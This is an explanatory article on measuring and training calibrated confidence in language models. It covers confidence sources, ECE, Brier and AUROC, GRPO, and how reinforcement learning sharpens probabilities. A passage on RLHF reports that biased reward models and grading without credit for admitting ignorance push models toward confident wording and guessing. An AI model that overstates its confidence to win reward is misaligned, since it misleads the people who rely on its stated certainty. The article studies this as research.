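# Training language models to state calibrated confidence: entropy scores and reinforcement learning

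## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

Large language models answer some questions incorrectly, and the wrong answers usually read as fluently as the right ones. A model with calibrated confidence gives each answer a probability that matches how often such answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) traces the mathematical form of calibration to Murphy and Epstein in 1967 and to Dawid in 1982.

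Such probabilities are most useful when another system or a person can take over. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that relies on its other sensors when its detection network has low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnostic system that passes uncertain cases to a doctor. A language model could similarly decline to answer or look something up. But the training that makes models better at answering also tends to make them overconfident. To address this, some researchers measure a model's uncertainty from the outside, often with entropy, a measure of how widely its predictions or sampled answers spread. Others use reinforcement learning to train the model to state calibrated confidence. In both approaches, confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and uncertainty is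 one minus confidence.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). To generate text, the software draws a token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same question can yield different answers on different runs.

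A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, temperature 2 changes them to about 0.60 and 0.40, and temperature 0.5 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16. At 0.1, the first token is drawn almost every time. Experiments on uncertainty often need both high and low temperatures. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sample at 1.0 to see how far a model's answers spread, and at 0.1 to get an answer close to its best, which they then grade.

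A base model has only learned to predict text. In one of Lambert's examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated almanac entries. Developers turn a base model into something people can use through post-training, which has three main stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response instead, by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct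 answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published family of models, introduced RLVR as a final stage after the other two. Developers do not always follow this order. One of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The other, DeepSeek-R1, alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and used preference-based rewards only towards the end. Two "post-trained" models may therefore have been trained quite differently, which could help explain differences in their calibration.

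### Calibration belongs to a set of questions

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration with one equation, which has to hold for every p between 0 and 1:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The bar reads "given that". Among 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the answer is wrong even if the model gives it a confidence of 0.8. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains in a note that once the model has committed to an answer, the objective probability that it is correct is 0 or 1, and any remaining uncertainty belongs to a predictor with limited information or computing power. A confidence of 0.8 therefore describes all the questions on which the model arrives at 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 such answers are correct, but its confidence doesn't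 show which ones. If it could identify the 20 wrong answers in advance, it would give them a lower number. A better-informed model might give the 80 correct answers 1.0 and the 20 wrong ones 0, which would also be calibrated and far more useful.

Calibration also depends on the distribution of questions over which the average is taken, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to each of 50 trivia questions, of which it gets 45 right, and to each of 50 maths problems, of which it gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole hundred, but underconfident on the trivia and overconfident on the maths. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it names the test set.

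### Four places to read a model's confidence

The equation requires a confidence value, but a language model, unlike an image classifier, has no single obvious one. Researchers have tried four ways to obtain one.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer's own tokens. This works well for multiple choice, where a single token (A, B, C or D) is the entire answer. It works less well for free text, where the same answer can be phrased in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of France. "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence ending in "Paris" are the same answer, but the model spreads its probability over these and every other phrasing. Long answers also have lower probabilities because more factors are multiplied together. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several ways researchers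 have tried to handle these problems, including using the probability of one key token, the likelihood of the whole sequence, or that likelihood adjusted for length. All of these are called token confidence, but they can give different values.

Measuring agreement among samples avoids the phrasing problem. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses at temperature 1, have another language model reduce each one to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears. If seven of ten responses reduce to "Paris", the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7. This takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single response, according to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026). Every response to the same question also gets the same score, however careful or sloppy its reasoning. And a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten gets a confidence of 0.9,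 a weakness that *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also notes in its survey of these methods.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or phrase, either along with its answer or when judging whether a proposed answer is true. Stated confidence takes a few extra tokens, and a person can read it without any tools. Without special training, though, it may carry almost no information about whether the answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when a prompt merely asked for a percentage, whether they were right or wrong.

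The fourth place is inside the network. As a model computes the next token, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer is correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier examples, including a 2023 classifier by Azaria and Mitchell that detects false statements from a model's activations. A probe adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the activations and a set of graded answers to train on, and it may fail on questions unlike those in the training set.

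Some methods combine stated confidence with token probabilities. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, and each digit stands for the middle of its range. One estimate averages these midpoints, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit, rather than using only the digit it writes. A model that puts 0.7 on the digit 9 and 0.3 on the digit 6 gets 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86.

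### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Nobody can check the defining equation directly, because a finite test contains few answers at any exact value of p. Guo and colleagues sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and for a calibrated model it follows the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues proposed in 2015, condenses the plot into one number:

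ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

The Brier score dispenses with bins. It takes the outcome of each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

For both, lower is better and 0 is perfect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures something else, namely whether correct answers get higher confidence than incorrect ones. The name comes from a curve that plots true positives against false positives at every possible threshold, but the area under the curve has a simpler reading. Pair every correct answer with every incorrect one:

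AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at confidence 0.9, of which six are right, and ten at 0.5, of which five are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group is half of the data, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the six correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the four wrong ones 0.81 each, and the ten answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. These add up to 5.8, so the score is 5.8 ÷ 20 = 0.29. For AUROC, the 11 correct and 9 incorrect answers form 99 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 30 pairs, and the two are tied in 49. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (30 + 24.5) ÷ 99, or about 0.55.

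Now replace every one of these numbers with 0.55, the model's overall accuracy.

| Confidence on the same 20 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten, 0.5 on ten | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 on all twenty | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 on ten, 0.5 on ten | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 |

The constant gets a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original, but it is useless for deciding which answers to double-check because it gives them all the same confidence, and no rescaling can change that. A low ECE alone therefore does not show that a model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. The last row keeps the original ranking but corrects 0.9 to 0.6. AUROC is unchanged because it depends only on the order, and the Brier score drops just below that of the constant. The original numbers did contain some information, though very little, and the overconfidence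 was hiding it.

The Brier score combines the two qualities. In the first row, 0.045 of the 0.29 comes from the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the remaining 0.245 comes from the mixture of right and wrong answers within each group. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* observes that proper scoring rules do not measure calibration directly. As the split shows, a model can improve its Brier score by better separating right answers from wrong ones while its calibration stays the same.

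Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLVR on questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, and they measured its confidence in several ways.

| Source of confidence (same model, same task) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the model states | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
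| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Separate language model fine-tuned to grade answers | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The scores in the first row are exactly what a model would get by writing "100%" every time. The token probabilities have a barely better ECE, but they rank the answers best of all four. On this task, the probe's Brier score was no better than that of always stating 0.63, the model's overall accuracy, which would score about 0.23, even though the probe's ECE was only 0.10.

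Probes can still be better calibrated than a model's stated probabilities. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a middle layer of a forecasting model ranked forecasts about as well as the model's stated probabilities (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758), with less than half their ECE (0.044 against 0.093). The two differed mostly in scale. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but much too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true only 44% of the time.

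Published comparisons also disagree about which source is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* compares three of them. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues found token confidence better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The paper itself finds that the best source can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. The four sources probably can't be put in a general order from best to worst. Readers can still ask that any result include a measure of calibration and a measure of ranking, on named questions.

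### How GRPO updates a model

Most attempts to improve a model's calibration by reinforcement learning need an algorithm that turns rewards into weight updates. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. "Policy" means the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

For each question, the model samples a group of responses, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. A reward function scores each response. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary:

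advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

It then adjusts the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and responses with a negative advantage become less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, and correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.87. Lambert describes this as a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. The bias also affects confidence when confidence is part of the reward. If all 16 responses are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals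 the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is then zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

To keep updates small, GRPO limits how much it can gain from changing a token's probability relative to the version of the model that produced the samples. The original version also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, though Damani and colleagues leave this penalty out. GRPO became popular mainly because it needs fewer computing resources than the older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

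The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that a lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-supported answer, and that declining to answer earns 0, the same as a confident mistake.

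## How post-training changes a model's confidence

A reward of 0 or 1 does not depend on how confident the model was, but the penalty used in pretraining does. For each token, that penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a type of question has two plausible answers, and the training text continues with A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. At a probability of 0.92, the average rises to 1.06 because the penalty is much larger each time B appears.

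In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) use this argument to explain why pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) favour calibration, provided the training data represent the task the model will face. The condition matters because if 60% of the training texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that matched them perfectly would give that wrong answer with confidence 0.6.

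### Early measurements

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had pretrained models judge whether their own answers were true, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. The models could assess their own claims to a useful degree, and Xie and colleagues note that calibration improved considerably with more examples in the prompt.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared reliability diagrams for one model before and after post-training, a direct comparison that most later studies lack. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's curve was close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model's was far from it. But the comparison covers only one model and one question format, and it measures confidence by the probability of the answer letter, so it doesn't show whether the confidence the model would state in words also got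 worse.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback stated confidence that was better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. This may be because post-training distorts the answer probabilities most directly, while a stated number is a separate prediction that can draw on what the model has learned about how people express doubt. The advantage isn't general, since it was absent in the RLVR model of Damani and colleagues.

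### Frontier models in 2026

The most widely published calibration figures for current models come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, 2,500 of which are now public. The prompt asks each model for an answer and a confidence. The published calibration error is a root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE. It squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

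Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results that Scale AI, a company that helped create the benchmark, had published by 1 May 2026. For comparison, the last column below shows the error of an imaginary model that has the same accuracy but always states 100% confidence. That error is 100 minus the accuracy.

| Model | Correct (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if it always stated 100% |
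|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy in this table, but its calibration error was almost as large as if its confidence had been 100% on every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was about as accurate and much better calibrated, though its error of 38 was still large.

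Calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* have fallen over time, but accuracy has risen, and that alone reduces an overconfident model's error. In August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam answered 25.3% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have had an error of about 75. By September 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard answered 54.8% correctly and had an error of 39, compared with about 45 for constant 100% confidence. The newer leader's error is smaller but closer to that baseline. A model can stay further below the baseline, as the second entry in September did by answering 46.5% correctly with an error of only 20.

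HLE probably makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. Scale Labs explain that a submitted question went to human reviewers only if several frontier models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. A model that is well calibrated in general will still look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. This selection most directly affects the models used as filters, though newer models may share many of their weaknesses.

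Faulty answer keys also make models look more overconfident than they are, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong. An investigation by FutureHouse, described on Wikipedia, suggested that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and retested several models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the full set rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and the error fell from 74 to 45. The remaining error of 49 on the corrected full set is too large for faulty answer keys to explain.

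System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, treat calibration as part of a wider subject. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one of the properties that make up honesty, and explains it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. In its summary of tests on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that hallucination "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. This suggests better accuracy but doesn't show whether calibration improved. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with two models that always state 0% confidence. The calibration error is zero for the model that is always wrong and 100% for the one that is always right.

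Frontier models can be very well calibrated on some practical tasks. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested two of them on 2,465 judgements about what police crash reports describe, comparing their answers against human labels. One had a calibration error of 0.0027, and a statistical test detected no miscalibration. The other overstated how often the features it was asked about were present, as did a specialised model built to return probabilities. Both frontier models had the same task and labels, so the difference must come from the models. Developers rarely publish enough about their training to show what caused it.

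### How maximising reward sharpens a distribution

Many reinforcement learning methods, including the original GRPO, maximise the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from a reference model. A coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty:

objective = average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probability of a response and its old one. Write π for the new probabilities, π_ref for the old ones and r for the rewards. Moving a little probability from answer B to answer A changes the average reward in proportion to r(A) − r(B). It changes the penalty in proportion to β times the difference between log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) and log(π(B)/π_ref(B)). At the optimum these two effects cancel, which gives

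π(A) ÷ π(B) = [π_ref(A) ÷ π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

With more than two answers, the same reasoning makes π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β).

Suppose that, on a set of questions the model can't tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, so it is calibrated. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so the expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. At β = 0.1, reinforcement learning multiplies the original odds of 1.5 by exp(2), or about 7.4, which gives odds of about 11. The model now gives A a probability of about 0.92 and B about 0.08, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

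This change increases the reward. When the model samples A with probability 0.6, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. At 0.92 it is right about 58% of the time, and if it always chose A it would be right 60% of the time. The same change would raise the pretraining penalty from 0.67 to 1.06, so the two objectives conflict on questions where the model is unsure.

A smaller β makes the effect stronger. A rises only to about 0.65 at β = 1, but reaches about 0.99 at β = 0.05. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps A below 1. In practice, training usually stops before the optimum and GRPO rescales the rewards, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than the final numbers.

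Each update makes the correct answer more likely, whether that is A or B. Since the model can't distinguish the questions where A is correct from those where B is, the updates partly cancel, and their net effect is to make A more likely. This effect weakens as A approaches certainty, but it doesn't reverse. Xie and colleagues describe this as a tendency for even slight advantages to end in near-certainty. The shift towards A also reduces token entropy, because the model concentrates its probability on fewer continuations.

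A user could have had the 60% accuracy without this training by sampling at a temperature near zero, and the model's original probabilities would still be available as a measure of confidence. Xie and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, keeping the model's own probabilities calibrated and sharpening the distribution only when generating text. But real reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason its way to answers it rarely reached before, which lowering the temperature would not do.

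### When people prefer confident answers

In the example above, the reward measured correctness accurately. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, and that model can be biased. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) traces the overconfidence of RLHF models to reward models that favour high stated confidence whether or not the response is good.

Under the formula for the optimum, even a modest bias in the reward model could make confident wording much more common. If a model words half of its answers confidently and the reward model gives confident wording an extra 0.2, then at β = 0.1 the confidently worded share rises to about 88%, among right and wrong answers alike. This bias changes how the model expresses confidence even if its answers stay the same, whereas sharpening changes the probabilities of the answers and can happen with an unbiased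 reward model.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies within Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. One calibrates the reward model, and the other adjusts how PPO calculates the reward from that model's scores. Neither would prevent the sharpening that comes from an accurate 0-or-1 reward. Grading that gives no credit for admitting ignorance also encourages a model to guess.

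### Repairing calibration after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues argue that PPO and GRPO both harm calibration through sharpening. They extend the argument to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO's loss keeps falling as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against a reference model. The loss has no term for how often the preferred response is correct.

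They tested GRPO and DPO, but not PPO, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters. For classification tasks, they took the probability of the model's chosen label and divided it by the total probability of all allowed labels. For maths and trivia questions, the model first wrote an answer, and a second prompt asked whether it was correct. The confidence was then

confidence = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

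This needs only one extra token and avoids the phrasing problem. Three copies of the model were trained for 1,600 steps on the same seven tasks, with 5,000 samples per task. The averages over the test questions were as follows.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After further SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After further GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
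| After further DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT improved both calibration and ranking by a wide margin. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but both gave a lower ECE than the released model had. The released model's last training stage was already GRPO, so the experiment shows that more GRPO failed to repair its calibration. It doesn't show how well calibrated the model was before the first round of GRPO.

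Higher accuracy explains part of the decrease in ECE. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher after GRPO, which would have reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 0.024 if confidence had stayed the same. The actual decrease was 0.028. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 although accuracy barely changed, so the shape of the confidence curve must have changed.

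Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size. The released model became nearly certain at too low an accuracy. In one group, its confidence averaged 0.98, but only 34% of the answers were correct. After GRPO, the jump to near-certainty happened at around 50% accuracy. Confidence averaged 0.01 in a group with 44% correct answers and 0.96 in the next group, with 67% correct. The SFT model's confidence averaged 0.46 in a group with 44% correct answers and 0.64 in a group with 64%.

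The reward probably caused this pattern. During GRPO, the model also earned 1 for a correct verdict on its own answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It maximises this reward by saying "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" otherwise. A model that does this perfectly always has a confidence of 0 or 1. Its confidence is too high for answers with more than a 50% chance of being right and too low for those with less, so sharpening causes underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

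SFT used the same kind of information differently. Its training data included right and wrong answers to maths and trivia questions, labelled as such, and the logarithmic penalty is lowest when the probability of "Yes" matches the share of correct answers. The model was therefore trained, under a proper scoring rule, on the same judgement that the test measured. The good result supports SFT on correctness labels from the same tasks, but it is weaker evidence that SFT in general, including imitation of long written answers, preserves calibration. The comparison with DPO is also uneven, because the rejected response in each maths or trivia pair was an empty string. DPO therefore saw no incorrect answers to those questions, although it did see wrong self-evaluations.

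For the maths and trivia examples, Xie and colleagues had the model generate its own solutions and kept correct ones. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 92.5% to 94.6%, while fine-tuning on GSM8K's original solutions reduced it to 83.1%.

They also tested whether the repair helps a system decide when to look something up. The model answered TriviaQA questions, and the system retrieved documents only when the model's confidence was below a chosen threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval only from 25% to 31%, because so few answers had a confidence between those values. With the SFT model, the same change increased the share from under 2% to over 83%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT system retrieved documents for 58% of the questions and gained 18.75 percentage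 points of accuracy, 95% of the gain from always retrieving.

The two models gained similar amounts when they retrieved at similar rates. The released model gained 7.9 points by retrieving for 21.5% of the questions, and the SFT model gained 8.3 points by retrieving for 19.4%. Even sharpened confidence was a fair guide to which answers needed retrieval. Better calibration mainly helped here by giving control over how often the system retrieved.

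### Does reinforcement learning cause the overconfidence?

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast on a content moderation test and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that Xie and colleagues also used. SFT reduced ECE to around 7% on CommonsenseQA and about 4% on content moderation, and some of the benefit carried over to out-of-distribution questions. GRPO models were about 3% more accurate than SFT models on average, but most of their predictions still had a confidence near 1, and their confidence looked almost the same as the starting model's.

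If the starting model is already close to certain about most answers, GRPO has little room to make it more overconfident, and the experiment can't show how the overconfidence arose. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also reports poor calibration in the base model, this time in its stated confidence, and RLVR, which rewarded only correct answers, did not fix it. The paper also gives a reason for caution about SFT as the remedy, since fine-tuning for calibration lowered AUROC on out-of-distribution questions from 0.66 to 0.61, meaning the model became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on those questions.

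Released models also differ in calibration more than a simple rule about post-training would predict. Xie and colleagues measured five of them without further training and found average ECEs from 0.111 for GLM4 (9 billion parameters) to 0.256 for Gemma3 (4 billion). On the four classification tasks, GLM4's ECE was between 0.016 and 0.086, close to what SFT achieved for Qwen3. On trivia questions without retrieved documents, its ECE was 0.315, worse than that of the released Qwen3. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, the larger model was better calibrated on average, but it was also more accurate, and higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is nearly always certain.

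Results also seem to conflict for reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that these models state their confidence more accurately than models without such reasoning. The sharpening argument would suggest poor calibration instead, because developers often train reasoning models with RLVR. Yoon and colleagues attribute the advantage to the model's ability to explore alternatives and backtrack as it reasons. But in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning can increase overconfidence.

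These two findings are compatible because Yoon and colleagues compare reasoning models with other models, while the finding from Mei and colleagues is about how much a reasoning model reasons. For instance, ECE might be 0.30 for an ordinary model, 0.15 for a reasoning model that thinks briefly and 0.20 for the same model when it thinks at length. The reasoning model would then be better calibrated than the ordinary one at either length, even though the extra reasoning made its calibration worse. A plausible reason for this is that a model that has written several pages in support of an answer bases its stated confidence on those pages, including any early mistake in them. Comparisons of long and short reasoning need to use the same questions, since models tend to reason longer about harder questions, which they more often get wrong.

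Neither finding contradicts the sharpening that Xie and colleagues measured, because they studied a different kind of confidence. They read the probability of a single "Yes" or "No", with no reasoning between the answer and the verdict. Yoon and colleagues look at the confidence a model states after reasoning. A model with badly sharpened token probabilities could still state a sensible confidence if its reasoning includes signs of doubt, such as two methods that gave different results.

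## Token entropy as an uncertainty score

Even a model with sharpened probabilities is less certain about some tokens than others. Entropy measures this uncertainty with one number for each position in the text:

H = −(sum over all tokens of p × log p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a token coming next. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.693. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.325. A model that puts all its probability on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads it evenly over 100,000 tokens has an entropy of about 11.5.

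Entropy isn't a probability, so an entropy of 0.325 does not mean that the answer has a 32.5% chance of being wrong. Converting entropy to a probability requires fitting a curve to entropies and graded answers. Platt scaling, for instance, fits a logistic curve.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, point out that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token drawn from it. In the second example, the entropy is 0.325 whether the model draws the likely token or the unlikely one, although their log-probabilities are −0.105 and −2.303. Entropy also changes with temperature. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1 give an entropy of 0.61, but the entropy is 0.67 at temperature 2 and 0.43 at 0.5, so scores computed at different temperatures are not comparable.

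### From single tokens to a whole response

Each token in a response has its own entropy, so a single score for the response has to combine these values. Suppose the six tokens of a short response have entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.69, 0.01, 0.33 and 0.02. The mean is 0.18 and the maximum is 0.69. If the response continued for another 94 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the mean would drop to 0.02 and the maximum would stay at 0.69. The mean can therefore hide one point of serious uncertainty in a long response. The maximum preserves it, but may also reflect harmless uncertainty between two synonyms, which is more likely to occur somewhere in a longer response.

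Another option is to use the probabilities of the tokens the model actually drew. Their product shrinks with length, so researchers often average the logarithms instead:

length-normalised log-probability = (sum of log p over the drawn tokens) ÷ number of tokens

For a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36, the length-normalised log-probability is −0.51, and exponentiating it gives 0.6. This score is closely related to mean entropy, because if a model draws many tokens from the same distribution, their average negative log-probability approaches the entropy of that distribution.

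A score can also use only a small part of the response, such as the tokens of the final answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) instead averages the probabilities of the least likely tokens anywhere in a long chain of reasoning, because most of the others are generic and reflect little of the reasoning's quality.

### Different wordings and early commitment

All of these scores count a choice between wordings as uncertainty. If a model gives "Paris" and "It's Paris" equal probability, the first token has an entropy of 0.693, the same as if the model were giving equal probability to Paris and Lyon. Grouping sampled answers by meaning avoids this. On classification tasks, it also helps to divide a label's probability by the total probability of the allowed labels. Xie and colleagues did this and improved AUROC by up to 33.1% over the raw probability.

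Reasoning before the answer causes the opposite error. Suppose a model's reasoning arrives at answer A in 60% of samples and at answer B in 40%. Once it has written "so the answer is A", it copies A into the answer field with a probability of perhaps 0.99, and it copies B just as reliably in the other samples. The final answer therefore has low entropy in every sample, even though the samples disagree. Its probability is conditional on the reasoning before it, so it doesn't reflect the uncertainty about the question, which lies earlier in the text.

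The average probability of the answer's tokens in the RLVR model of Damani and colleagues illustrates this. On HotpotQA, their set of questions about several paragraphs, this score had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36. Since the model was right 63% of the time, overconfidence of that size implies an average answer probability of about 0.99. The score ranked answers fairly well, probably through small differences close to 1, but greatly overstated their chance of being right. Damani and colleagues also explain this by saying that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning. On six datasets it had not trained on, AUROC was only 0.60 and ECE was 0.42. A rescaling fitted to HotpotQA could correct the score's calibration there, but it could not improve the weaker ranking on the other datasets.

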